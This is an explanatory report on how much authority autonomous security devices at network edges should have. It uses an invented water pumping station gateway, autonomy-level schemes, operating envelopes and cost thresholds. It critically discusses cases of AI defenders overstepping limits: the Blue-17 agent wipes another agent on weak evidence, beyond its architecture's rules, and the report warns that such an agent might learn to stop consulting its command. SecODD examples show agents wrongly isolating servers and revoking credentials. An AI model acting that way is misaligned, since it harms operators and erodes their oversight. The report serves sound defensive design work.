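# How much decision authority to give autonomous security devices at the network edge

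## What these devices are and what they can decide

A defensive edge device is a device, or software on one, that protects a local site at its connection to a wider network and can act on what it detects. An ordinary firewall that drops a connection from an unknown address fits this definition. More ambitious designs isolate equipment, refuse commands or stop data from leaving, and a few would plan and carry out an entire response without human supervision. Someone has to decide in advance which of these actions the device may take on its own. That person needs to know what the device can monitor from its position in the network and how its mistakes would affect the site.

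### Where the edge is

*Security considerations for edge devices*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security with contributions from agencies in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, defines the network edge as a logical boundary between the network an organisation manages and outside networks it cannot trust. Administrators decide where that boundary lies. All traffic in either direction should pass through a device there that applies the organisation's security rules. A router directs traffic, a firewall allows or refuses it, and a VPN gateway ends encrypted tunnels from elsewhere. An organisation can have several such boundaries, for example with a second firewall between its public web server and the systems that run its daily work.

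That guidance deals with corporate networks. When CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the publication, its list of edge devices also included Internet of Things devices and internet-facing operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Edge devices therefore also include home routers and the factory gateways that separate machine controllers from the office network. In an electrical substation, the gateway passes readings and switching commands between the equipment and the grid operator. On a truck or ship, the edge device connects the onboard control network to a radio or satellite link, which routinely drops and reconnects.

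Edge devices also attract attackers because many have public addresses that anyone can reach. In a February 2026 fact sheet, the FBI and partner agencies warned that state-backed attackers get into networks and stay there by using firewalls, routers and VPN gateways that no longer receive vendor support. An attacker who takes over such a device can do anything the device has permission to do.

In an invented example, a security gateway at an unstaffed, remote water pumping station sits between the pump controllers (small industrial computers that start and stop the pumps) and a control centre many kilometres away. Pressure and tank level readings go out, commands come in, and a maintenance contractor occasionally logs in from outside. The gateway handles 100,000 events a day (connections, commands, transfers and login attempts), a little over one a second, and nearly all are routine. Sometimes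 the link to the control centre fails. The pumps then continue with their last settings, and the operators can neither monitor the station nor send it anything.

### What the device does there

The gateway observes, judges, acts and recovers in a repeating cycle. It collects traffic and logs, compares them with rules or learned patterns of normal behaviour, and acts if the comparison suggests a problem. Recovery means returning the site to a working state, often by rollback, which restores the state that existed before the device acted. A person can also use an override to stop or reverse the action. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, observed that current tools are mostly "watchers" that do little about recovery and leave it to human analysts and administrators.

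The usual actions, roughly in order of how much they disturb the site, are these:

- raise an alert, or start recording in more detail
- block one connection, or all traffic from one address
- refuse a single command, such as an order to stop both pumps
- hold or block a transfer of data out of the site
- stop a program or quarantine a file
- isolate one piece of equipment from the rest
- cut the link between the site and the outside

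The order is only rough, because refusing one command at the wrong moment could do more damage at the pumping station than isolating a spare sensor for a week.

A device's *authority* is the set of actions it may take. Its *autonomy* is how far it may use that authority without a person's approval. The two can vary independently. A gateway that can cut the station's link only after an operator confirms has wide authority but little autonomy. A plain firewall has narrow authority but nearly complete autonomy, because nobody approves each packet it drops. The *operating envelope* is the written statement of the equipment, times, data and actions to which the autonomy applies.

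Devices also differ in how they arrive at a response. Fixed automation carries out a response that somebody wrote in advance, whereas other devices select among responses according to the situation. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) borrowed this distinction from robotics and built a six-level scale on it, from no tools to a fully autonomous system, which he regards as aspirational. The levels are not much help with a gateway, because the scale mostly concerns tools that test security by attacking it, and he works for a company that builds one of the tools he rates. The concern behind the scale still applies to gateways, because a buyer who mistakes fixed automation for something adaptive may cut back on supervision before the device meets a case its rules do not cover.

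Mayoral-Vilches uses "autonomy" to mean both adaptive behaviour and the absence of a human checkpoint. Devices at the edge often have one without the other. A fixed firewall rule takes effect without human approval, while an AI assistant may weigh a dozen responses without having permission to carry out any of them.

### Why decide on the spot

One reason to let these devices act on their own is speed. Kott's examples are cars and aircraft whose controls an attacker has seized, where the defence has seconds or less. At a pumping station, a full tank gives the operators more time, but an abrupt stop of the pumps can send a pressure surge down the pipe before anyone reads an alarm. SecurityWeek, covering a British plan of July 2026 for AI-driven national cyber defence, reported that discovering a vulnerability now takes minutes instead of weeks. That is a good argument for patching faster,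 but weaker evidence of how quickly an intrusion unfolds once the attacker is inside, which is what matters in deciding whether a gateway should act without human approval.

The other reason is that the link to the control centre may be down or carrying false data. Kott expects sophisticated malware to degrade or falsify a system's communications with its monitoring centre as one of its first moves. Falsification is worse, because the operators keep seeing healthy readings while the gateway receives orders that only appear to come from them. For the pumping station, this seems the stronger of the two arguments because it applies even when the attacker is slow, since only the gateway can decide anything while the link is down. Kott adds that there are too few human experts, which would be a problem even if every link worked.

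The risk to weigh against all this is a false block, in which the device stops a legitimate command, connection or transfer. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) warned in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* that a false alarm in an autonomous agent denies its own side essential communication. Suppose the tank is low and an operator sends the command to start the second pump, but the gateway rejects it because the operator is on an unfamiliar laptop. If nobody corrects this, the town loses water without an attack. Defences have caused real outages, which are discussed in "When the device is wrong, broken or attacked".

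### A design for an agent that chooses

Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group worked out what a device that plans its own responses would have to contain. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018; second release dated September 2019) describes the result, a blueprint for an agent that finds and defeats malware on a single military platform, such as a vehicle, a vessel or a drone. Kott and colleagues assumed that malware was already on one of the platform's computers, that an enemy was jamming the radio, and that nobody aboard had the time or the skill to deal with the malware. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no agent with these capabilities yet existed.

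The design has five main functions: sensing and working out the state of the system, planning and selecting actions, collaborating with other agents or a command centre, executing the actions, and learning. They draw on stored knowledge of what the system looks like when healthy and when degraded, what has happened recently, what each action tends to lead to, and what the agent's goals are. A decision goes like this:

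1. Sensors gather data about the defended system and about the agent itself.
2. The agent compares the current state with patterns it has learned, and asks the sensors for more if it cannot tell what is going on.
3. If the pattern looks like trouble, the planner puts together several possible responses from a repertoire of actions.
4. The selector ranks them by such things as cost, risk and time to take effect. It strips out steps that don't suit the situation and adds precautions.
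5. The agent sends out the orders and tells its sensors what to watch, so that it can see whether the plan is working.
6. If a step fails or has bad effects, the agent adjusts the plan. The outcome goes into what it has learned.

The agent may consult its command or other agents if it cannot reach a usable conclusion alone. Kott later noted that when there is no time to plan or consult, the agent may have to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules. This weakens the argument from speed. In the fastest emergencies the agent behaves like fixed automation, so speed alone justifies only a good set of rules. The case for a planner is much stronger when the agent has lost its link and cannot ask for instructions, but has time to plan.

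Kott and colleagues would let the agent take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it resides. A remote controller, human or automated, should be able to observe, direct and change what the agent does whenever communications allow. They acknowledge that the agent might "break" the computer it defends, but accept that risk because the alternative in war may be death and destruction. That reasoning does not fully apply to a water utility, because on most days nobody is attacking the pumping station, and any harm the gateway does on those days is not offset by preventing an attack.

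One of their examples shows the agents' mildest responses, which are mostly alerts, refusals and isolation, with people on hand to finish the job. Malware gets into a parked military vehicle from infected maintenance equipment, then scans the onboard network for other systems to attack. An agent on the first computer detects the scan and alerts the rest. The malware still changes a configuration file on a second system. By the time it tries the radio, the agent there has blocked configuration changes made without special privileges, and the attack stalls. The agents isolate their systems, and the maintenance crew investigates and finds the malware.

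De Lucia and colleagues describe a harsher scenario, in which an agent is cut off from its command. The agent, Blue-17, guards a soldier's device. At 0.2 seconds it detects suspicious activity by a hostile program, Red-35, and almost at once requests instructions from its command node. By 3 seconds it has received no answer, so it contacts two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23. They receive the message, but no reply gets back in time. At 12 seconds Blue-17 acts alone and diverts Red-35 into a decoy environment where it can watch what the program does. At 23 seconds a reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature. Blue-17 infers that an enemy has compromised Blue-23, quarantines it, and at about 28 seconds overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself. The times are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real system.

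De Lucia and colleagues explained that Blue-17 chose the decoy because it was not confident in its detection, and a decoy is a fairly mild response to a program that might be harmless. But they went on to say that an agent acting with no human involvement must be highly confident in both the detection and the response. For low or moderate confidence, they offered a semi-autonomous version that waits for a human analyst, which is no use to an agent whose messages go unanswered.

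The ending is harder to defend, because an invalid signature is a good reason to ignore a message but much weaker evidence that the sender is in enemy hands. A message damaged on a jammed link could fail the same check. Yet Blue-17 wipes another device's defender on that evidence, which seems to conflict with the reference architecture's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer. At a pumping station, the equivalent would be a gateway that receives one garbled message from the next station's gateway and reinstalls that gateway's software. An agent that learns from such episodes might also learn to stop asking its command at all, a danger discussed in "Keeping a person able to intervene".

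### How much authority such systems have now

The best available count comes from *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), whose current version covers papers published between January 2023 and May 2026. The survey found some capability to execute actions in all 47 offensive systems and 85.7% of the 35 defensive ones. The levels underlying these percentages suggest that offensive and defensive systems differ more in their freedom to act than the percentages alone indicate.

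| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems (47) | Defensive systems (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend only | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator as a "copilot" | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carry out parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Work from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

The 85.7% figure includes all defensive systems at Level 1 or above, including copilots. Without the copilots, 15 of the 35 defensive systems remain (about 43%), compared with 44 of the 47 offensive ones. Only five defensive systems (14.3%) reach Level 3. The share of defensive systems that keep some form of human approval is also 85.7%, because Levels 0 and 3 happen to contain five systems each.

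Even a Level 3 system does not necessarily cut links. The defensive example that Shahriar and colleagues give for that level deals with threat intelligence, which means gathering and interpreting reports about attackers. When defensive systems do act, they generally do lower-risk work such as sorting alerts or running predefined fixes. Only six papers in the survey covered incident response. The survey attributes this to the serious operational consequences that quarantining machines or disabling connections can have, so designers also have to consider the risk of false blocks.

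Shahriar and colleagues classified only research-paper designs for agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and left out of this comparison any system that serves both attack and defence. The percentages therefore exclude ordinary firewalls, routers and industrial gateways, which already block traffic every day without human approval. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends configuring firewalls to refuse unknown traffic by default. The survey gives a fair picture of how cautious designers of AI defenders are, but almost no indication of how much edge equipment already acts alone.

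For critical infrastructure, more ambitious agents are still largely at the planning stage. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, reported in July that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre intends to build Cyber Shield, a system in which autonomous agents would find weaknesses and defend networks in real time. The agency says several elements of the system need further research.

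## Choosing which actions the device may take without asking

Whoever sets the device's authority has to choose a level of autonomy for each action, because a single setting for the whole device will be too loose for some actions or too tight for others. Permission for a gateway to block an outside address without asking should not by itself include permission to cut the site's only link, even if the same detection could prompt both. A mistaken block delays somebody by a few minutes, but cutting the link by mistake leaves a pumping station out of contact with the people who run it.

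The work has four steps: listing what the device can do, rating each action, assigning each a level of autonomy, and writing down where and when that level applies.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list should cover everything the device can do, including responses that the vendor switched on by default and nobody at the site has thought about. Actions that share a name often need separate lines. "Block" might mean refusing one address for an hour or refusing every outside address until further notice, and isolating the pumping station's spare sensor is a different decision from isolating a pump controller.

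Each action then gets four ratings:

- reversibility: how fast someone can restore the earlier state, and who is able to do it
- reach: how much equipment and how many people the action touches directly
- dependence: which other systems stop working properly as a result
- cost of delay: what the site loses if the device waits for a person

Reversibility, reach and dependence describe the harm from acting wrongly, and cost of delay describes the harm from waiting. It is better to keep these two kinds of harm apart than to add them into one score, since an action can be both dangerous and urgent, and an average would make it look ordinary. For the gateway, the ratings might look like this:

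| Action | Undoing it | Reach | What depends on it | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in more detail, raise an alert | Nothing to undo | None | Staff attention | Lost evidence |
| Block one outside address | Seconds, from the control centre | One outside party | Perhaps the contractor's login | The attacker keeps trying |
| Isolate the spare sensor | Seconds, from the control centre | One sensor | Nothing at present | Small |
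| Isolate one pump controller | Seconds to reconnect, longer to restore the pump | One pump | Pressure and tank level | The attacker may change pump settings |
| Cut the remote link | A site visit, unless something restores it automatically | The whole station | All monitoring and remote commands | The attacker keeps remote access |
| Reinstall a controller's software | Hours, from a saved copy | One pump | Pressure and tank level | Malware stays in place |

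Refusing a command and holding a data transfer are missing because their ratings depend on the specific command or data. The next two sections cover them.

Reversibility is the easiest of the four to get wrong. Removing a firewall rule takes a second, but if the rule blocked the command to refill the tank, removing it does not refill the tank. If the gateway cuts the remote link, it could restore the link with one instruction, but the operators cannot send that instruction over the cut link. They have to drive to the station to reverse the action.

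Security staff cannot fill in this table alone. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, argued in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) that an organisation's leadership has to name the processes that must keep running, and the security specialists then configure the limits to match. At a water utility, pump engineers are probably the people who know how long the tank lasts with both pumps off.

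Slankamenac's principle is to "automate according to consequence". Actions with limited effect that are easy to undo can run with little or no approval. The AI has less authority over actions that reach further, are harder to reverse, or change who has access to what, and he would put some actions off limits entirely. He also warned against requiring approval for every step, because this brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

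### Estimating how risky an action is

A defensive action is hard to rate partly because it takes place on a system that people are using. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applied this point to AI in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* in September 2026. An attacker's automated tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as planted malware contacting its owner. A defender's tool often gets no such signal, and its mistakes harm the organisation it protects, as when a new firewall rule breaks a business function. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported Chismon's conclusion that a human has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Chismon added that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the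 company's computers and a botched defence that does the same.

The post also describes a method for finding actions that are safe enough to automate, based on five risk factors: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

The four ratings above already include reach and reversibility. Impact and criticality seem to split "dependence" into how badly the action disrupts its target and how much that target matters. Isolating the spare sensor disrupts it completely, but hardly anyone needs it. Slowing traffic to a pump controller slightly disrupts something the town relies on. A single rating could give both actions the same middling score.

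Predictability is a useful criterion alongside how small an action is and how easily it can be undone. Blocking an outside address looks harmless if the utility knows who uses it. But if the maintenance contractor connects through a mobile network, an address that carries other customers' traffic today may carry the contractor's tomorrow. Blocking it is still a small action and easy to undo, but nobody can predict whom it will affect.

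None of the five factors covers the harm caused by waiting, which is reasonable in a method for estimating an action's risk. But a high score isn't enough to decide that the device should wait, because a risky action can still be better than a half-hour delay. The person deciding also needs the rating for harm caused by delay.

According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a human and do not affect a system directly. Chismon suggested starting with tasks such as using AI to summarise threat intelligence for analysts. However, a gateway that only advises cannot help while the link is down.

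Chismon also conceded that the method depends on proving that "low risk" actions really are low risk, which nobody can yet do reliably. He said more research is needed on how to prove this deterministically, meaning with certainty and not just with high probability. ITPro gave two of his examples. One is whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. The other is whether AI could take apart a system and its compiled programs and show exactly which network calls the system could ever make. With either proof, a defender could block everything else and know that nothing legitimate would break.

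The problem with the log approach is that a log records only what has happened, while a proof has to cover what could happen. Suppose the pumping station has a backup connection that the utility uses only when the main link fails. Three months of logs from a quiet period would show no traffic on it. A gateway that blocks unused routes would close it, and nobody would find out until the main link went down. Analysing the programs avoids this problem but is much harder. A pump controller that runs one small, fixed program is plausibly among the better candidates for this analysis, and an office laptop among the worst.

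For now, "low risk" on the list is an estimate that somebody has to take responsibility for. Industry advice is to make that estimate as testable as possible. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs recommended approving whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with clear ownership of the equipment, deterministic validation and tested rollback. Any utility can establish ownership and test rollback. Deterministic validation may mean only simple checks before each change, which are feasible. If it means proving that the change is harmless, Chismon lists that problem as unsolved.

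The NCSC's interim advice on AI agents in general, summarised in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is that an organisation should first identify how much autonomy an agent will have and how much risk the organisation will accept. It should then look at the safeguards the AI model already has and add more wherever the consequences of failure would exceed that level of risk. If a buyer instead starts with a product's safeguards and grants whatever autonomy they seem to cover, the vendor's choice of features determines how much risk the buyer takes on.

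### A level for each action or one for the whole device

Two published schemes divide autonomy into levels, and they differ over what the level belongs to. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is a table in which an organisation records its decisions about AI agents that do security work. The accompanying checklist, *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, attaches a level to each class of action. There are five levels:

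- L0, manual: a person does the work
- L1, advisory: the AI drafts and a person acts
- L2, supervised: the AI acts after approval
- L3, conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions
- L4, independent: the AI acts and a person audits

Actions also fall into five classes. *Read* means querying data, and *write* means making changes the AI can undo on its own. *Send* means communicating beyond the team, *spend* means committing money or quota, and *delete* means removing something that can be restored only from a backup, if at all. The same agent can therefore read logs at L4 while a person approves everything it deletes.

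These classes suit an office better than a pumping station. Blocking one address and cutting the remote link both count as "write" because they are changes the gateway can undo by itself, but cutting the link could cost a hundred times as much. The checklist partly makes up for this with a separate rule that requires approval for actions that have a wide reach or can't be undone quickly, however confident the AI appears. For a gateway with perhaps a dozen possible actions, it is simpler to skip the classes and give each action its own level.

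The checklist is more useful on how to keep decisions up to date. It recommends giving every level an expiry date, after which anything above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it. It also recommends setting a threshold for revisiting a level, such as people undoing two of the AI's actions in a quarter. To justify more autonomy, it suggests making an action recoverable, for instance by having the AI disable an unused firewall rule instead of deleting it.

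That last number would have to differ between actions. Two wrong cuts of the remote link in a quarter would be plenty of reason to reconsider. But if the gateway blocks 50 addresses a day, it makes about 4,500 blocks in a quarter, and two reversals would be 0.04% of them. Slankamenac talks of accepting that one or two percent of an agent's immediate actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand, which for these blocks would mean 45 to 90 reversals.

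Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, attach the level to the system as a whole. Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026), in *Self-Healing by design*, proposed six principles for ships, aircraft and other complex systems that repair themselves after a cyberattack. One principle is that the system's autonomy should be proportional to its owner's appetite for risk. They gave three example levels:

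- low: the system mainly keeps logs and may take no action of its own that could interfere with operations
- medium: it may take some actions alone, such as limited configuration changes, but has to inform a person and get approval for several others
- high: it can take high-stakes decisions without human intervention and adapt its own rules

"Medium" authority covers most of the disputed cases, but it doesn't specify which actions the device may take without asking. An owner who chooses it still has to decide about each action. Finner and colleagues' demonstration, a vehicle-steering application called OpPic, illustrates this because it uses rules for particular actions under particular conditions.

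OpPic's defence periodically restarts a software component from a clean copy, which removes malware that lives in memory. On a cloud service with many identical web servers, this causes almost no disruption. OpPic, however, has only two components that produce the picture a user steers by, a richer primary and a simpler alternate, and stopping the wrong one leaves the user without a picture to steer by. The primary therefore restarts only after a switch to the alternate, with a countdown that the user can shorten or postpone, though not indefinitely. If the user has already switched to the alternate, OpPic delays the alternate's restart, because the switch is a sign that something is wrong.

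The countdown, in which the device acts unless somebody objects in time, is worth borrowing as a middle setting between asking first and acting immediately. It suits actions that can wait a minute, when a person is usually watching. At the pumping station, however, nobody can object while the link is down, so the countdown becomes full autonomy with a short delay. The rule has to state whether the device may still act when nobody can object.

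Finner and colleagues also discuss deliberately not responding, for example when a crew keeps an important radar running even though an attacker has probably compromised it. For the gateway, this would mean leaving a suspect pump controller connected while the town fights a large fire.

A device-wide level is still useful as a ceiling. If the gateway fails a check of its own software, it makes sense to drop every action to "low" at once, whatever its level was before. Finner and colleagues suggest that autonomy might also be "proportional" to the health of the protected system. Taken literally, this gives the device more autonomy when the system is healthier, yet in their cloud example the restarts may speed up as health declines. There is some logic to either direction, because delay does more harm when the system is unhealthy, but the device's information about it is also less reliable.

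### Writing the operating envelope

Assigning a level of authority to each action doesn't account for the circumstances. Isolating a pump controller is riskier while the second pump is disassembled than at night with a full tank. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) offers the most precise proposal for specifying these circumstances. It borrows the operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars, where the term means the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself.

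Their version has four dimensions: *A*, the kinds of asset; *T*, the periods of time; *D*, the sensitivity of the data; and *P*, the permitted responses. The envelope is then

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

The envelope is the set of combinations of asset, time period, data type and response in which the utility permits the device to act without asking. If the gateway distinguishes five assets, three periods, two data types and six responses, the utility has 180 combinations to choose from.

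A set of combinations can exclude a pairing of action and asset that four separate lists would allow. Suppose the list of assets contains the contractor's address and the control centre's address, and the list of actions contains "block". Separate lists then allow the gateway to block the control centre, which in effect cuts the remote link, although the action is listed only as "block". A set of combinations can allow the gateway to block the contractor but not the control centre.

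Kang and colleagues apply the four dimensions to a company's security operations centre, the team that watches its networks. The agent may isolate test machines and sandboxed identities or revoke their access, but it needs approval from two people to act on customer-facing services and powerful production accounts. It may act by itself during supervised normal operation and in approved quiet periods, but may only advise if it lacks current information about planned changes. Sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit authorisation in advance. The agent may observe, send alerts, slow traffic and isolate a single machine, but it may not revoke credentials across the whole organisation.

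The table lists customer-facing services under "forbidden values", even though two approvals allow action on them. A site that copies the format should use different words for "never" and "not without approval", because an engineer reading the table during an incident may not have time to work out which applies.

The envelope can also change with the situation. A further condition, Φ, depends on factors such as the severity of an incident and how recently the system has proved that its software is intact. In the paper's example, strong signs of ransomware and a fresh proof of integrity may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production machine that the fixed envelope puts out of bounds. This example doesn't quite match the formal definition, which applies Φ only to combinations already inside the envelope, so Φ could not add new ones.

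The practical objection is more serious. If signs of a severe attack widen the device's authority, an attacker who can fake those signs can use the device to do damage. At the pumping station, it would be safer if unusual circumstances could automatically narrow the envelope but not widen it. If the utility wants wider powers in an emergency, it can write those combinations down in advance and test them like any others.

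Kang and colleagues add four control states, which describe what the agent is doing at a given moment:

- s0, advisory: the agent proposes and a human ratifies
- s1, reversible automated: the agent acts, and rollback must be possible within a set time
- s2, high-impact automated: the agent takes a serious action that someone authorised in advance, and a person must review it afterwards
- s3, halt: the agent stops, and its authority shrinks to a minimum

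Each of the first three states has a corresponding tier, which determines the organisation's obligations. In tier T1 the agent only advises, and ordinary rules for AI suffice. T2 covers reversible actions and requires a risk assessment, override, logging, rollback and control of updates. T3 covers high-impact actions and adds, among other things, formal authorisation and independent validation. The tiers also help allocate responsibility, as discussed in "Who answers for what the device does". The states are accompanied by a measure of whether a qualified person could override the action in time, which is discussed in "Keeping a person able to intervene".

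The three schemes line up roughly as follows:

| Who decides | Security Autonomy Matrix | Finner and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, with the device logging or advising | L0, L1 | Low | s0 |
| The device proposes, a person approves | L2 | Part of medium | s0 |
| The device, within limits | L3 | Part of medium | s1 |
| The device, with review afterwards | L4 | High | s2 |
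| Nobody delegates anything for now | No equivalent | No equivalent | s3 |

The boundary between s1 and s2 is the weakest point for a site like the pumping station, because an action can be quick to reverse and still have a high impact. For example, the paper lists freezing a service account on a critical system as an s2 action, but its first test scenario assigns s1 to an agent that freezes a service account after an alarm on a critical server. A cautious utility would assign the state by the worse of the two properties. Cutting the remote link would then belong in s2, even if a timer restores the link within minutes.

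Kang and colleagues tried the framework on two invented failures. In one, an agent detects bulk file renaming on an important server, classifies it as ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, and customers lose a service. The action falls outside the envelope because nobody had entered the migration as a permitted circumstance. Kang and colleagues propose limiting the agent to advice when information about planned changes is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of asset.

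In the other failure, a clock drifts during maintenance and time-based one-time passwords stop working. The agent detects a burst of failed logins, infers an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. The authors would remove the agent's power to revoke credentials this way and give it milder responses, such as limiting the rate of login attempts or blocking a single source. A remote station whose clock depends on an unreliable link could easily have the same problem when the contractor tries to log in.

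Both scenarios support treating any combination nobody has written down as outside the envelope. But they are weak evidence that the framework works, because Kang and colleagues constructed the failures and then applied their own criteria to them. They describe the evaluation as analytic, not as a measurement of any deployed system. SecODD is a proposal, and it does not yet show whether a real site would have written the migration into its envelope in time.

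### When to act at once

The envelope determines where the device may act alone. Inside it, the device must still decide how certain it needs to be before acting, and a short calculation gives an initial estimate.

Let *p* be the probability that the event is a real attack, *C* the loss from acting wrongly, and *H* the extra loss from a real attack while the device waits for a person. Assume for now that the person always decides correctly and that asking causes no other loss.

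If the device acts at once, it loses *C* when there was no attack, so its average loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits, it loses *H* when there was an attack, so its average loss is *p* × *H*. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C < p × H

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

When comparing acting immediately with asking a person first, we can ignore the disruption the action causes during a real attack, because a person who decides correctly would order the same action a little later.

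If *H* is 5,000 for the gateway, in any currency, and wrongly blocking one outside address costs 200, mostly for the time someone spends fixing it, the threshold is 200 / 5,200, or 3.8%. Wrongly cutting the remote link costs 20,000, for a site visit and some hours of running the station without remote monitoring, so the threshold is 20,000 / 25,000, or 80%.

At a 3.8% threshold, the gateway could be wrong in 25 of every 26 such blocks and still break even, since 25 mistakes at 200 each cost as much as one prevented loss of 5,000. So low a threshold is reasonable because each mistake costs so little. A uniform tolerance for errors makes little sense when the cost of a mistake varies between actions. Insisting on at most 2% wrong decisions in the least certain cases would imply a threshold of 98%, which fits an action whose mistakes cost 49 times *H*, or 245,000. Slankamenac's one or two percent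 is a looser demand because it is an average over all actions, and a device that acts only above 80% will often be much surer than that.

The threshold for cutting the link is less certain than the threshold for blocking an address. If *H* is 10,000, the threshold for blocking an address falls from 3.8% to 2.0%, which changes little in practice, but the threshold for cutting the link falls from 80% to 67%. Rare disasters matter even more. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a wrong cut leads to an empty tank and costs 1,000,000 instead of 20,000. The average cost of a wrong cut is then 69,000, and the threshold rises from 80% to 93%. Nobody at the utility can estimate that probability with much confidence.

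This is the best argument for the flat rule in *Tips for Leaders* that wide-reaching actions need approval however sure the AI sounds. The rule appears to contradict the calculation, which allows any action once *p* is high enough, but a device's stated confidence is not *p*. "Setting indicators for trust in an automated decision" explains how to get a reliable estimate of *p*. Until the utility has one, the flat rule is the sensible choice for the remote link. The rule matters much less for address blocks, because a mistaken block does little harm.

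When the link is down, the gateway has to decide without a person, but the outage does not by itself justify acting on weaker evidence. A longer wait for a person increases both *H*, because a real attacker has more time, and *C*, because a false block lasts longer. Suppose a wrongly isolated pump controller costs 1,000 a minute and an attack left to run costs 250 a minute. With a person 20 minutes away, *C* is 20,000, *H* is 5,000 and the threshold is 80%. With the link down for eight hours, *C* is 480,000, *H* is 120,000 and the threshold is still 80%. The threshold falls only if the damage from a false block stops growing at some point, for instance because the gateway automatically reconnects the controller after half an hour.

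The assumption that the person decides correctly is the most doubtful one. Suppose the operator dismisses a real attack with probability *m*, which leads to a further loss *L*, and wrongly approves the action with probability *f* when there is no attack. Asking now costs *p* × (*H* + *mL*) + (1 − *p*) × *fC* on average, and the threshold becomes

p > (1 − f)C / ((1 − f)C + H + mL)

If both error rates are 10% and *L* is 100,000, the threshold for cutting the link falls from 80% to about 55%, and the threshold for blocking an address falls from 3.8% to 1.2%. Both kinds of human error lower the thresholds, because missing attacks makes waiting for the operator more dangerous and approving false alarms makes it less useful.

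A bad approver is not a reason to let the device act more freely. If an operator approves every request without reading it, *m* is 0 and *f* is 1, and the formula gives a threshold of zero, so the gateway would cut the link on the faintest suspicion. This threshold is wrong because the formula compares acting only with asking, and asking this operator is the same as acting late. Acting should instead be compared with doing nothing, which costs *H* + *L*, or 105,000, if the attack is real. Acting is then better only when *p* exceeds 20,000 / 125,000, or 16%. Below that, the gateway should neither cut the link nor send a request, because the operator would approve the cut anyway. The better remedy is an approver who reads the requests, and sending fewer of them would probably help.

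### The gateway's permissions

Together, the ratings, the envelope and the cost rule might produce the following Security Autonomy Matrix levels for the pumping station.

| Action | Level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Record in more detail, raise an alert | L4 | At any time |
| Block one outside address | L3 | Above 3.8%; never the control centre's address; the block ends after an hour |
| Isolate the spare sensor | L3 | Only while nobody is using it as a replacement |
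| Isolate one pump controller | L2 | Never while the other pump is out of service |
| Cut the remote link | L2 | L3 only with a tested probability above 80% and a way to restore the link without a site visit |
| Reinstall a controller's software | L0 | Maintenance staff only, at the station |

The spare sensor has a condition attached because its rating can change overnight. If the main sensor fails and the operators switch to the spare, an action that was nearly harmless the day before could leave the pumps running without a tank reading. The gateway has no record of the switch unless somebody enters it, so the utility needs to include the gateway's permissions in its maintenance checklist. The utility also needs to set a date when the L3 permissions drop to L2 unless a named person renews them.

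At L2 the gateway can do nothing about a compromised pump controller while the link is down, which is when an attacker would most want one. The utility could let the gateway isolate the controller during an outage if the tank is full and the other pump is working properly, with automatic reconnection after half an hour to limit the damage from a mistake. An attacker would regain the controller after that half hour, so isolation would mainly give someone time to reach the station.

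## When a device should refuse a command

Nearly all the commands that reach the gateway at the pumping station come from the utility's own operators. If the gateway refuses one by mistake, the people responsible for the water supply can't do their job, possibly when they most need to. The utility should therefore list the grounds on which the gateway may refuse a command, and the gateway should let every other command through.

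### Grounds for refusal

Each ground depends on different information, and some of it is much harder to keep accurate than the rest.

| Ground | Example at the pumping station | What the gateway has to know |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot verify the sender | A start command without a valid signature | Which keys are valid |
| The sender lacks the right | The contractor, who may only read pump data, tries to change a pump's speed | Who may do what |
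| The command would cause physical harm | An order that would drain the tank | Levels, flows and limits |
| The command is wrong for the site's present state | A remote start while a technician has the pump open | What work is under way |
| The command would disable the defence or its records | An order to delete the gateway's logs | Which settings and files protect the site |

A valid signature doesn't fully establish who sent a command. *SEAL-DT* (2026), a framework for testing security on simulated copies of physical systems, checks the credential, the freshness of the message and the sender's authority separately. Without a freshness check, an attacker could record a genuine signed order to stop the pumps and resend it a month later. In the framework's vehicle example, a message counts as fresh for only two seconds, which is too short for a station whose link sometimes delivers messages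 late. The gateway could instead accept each numbered command only once and let it expire after a few minutes.

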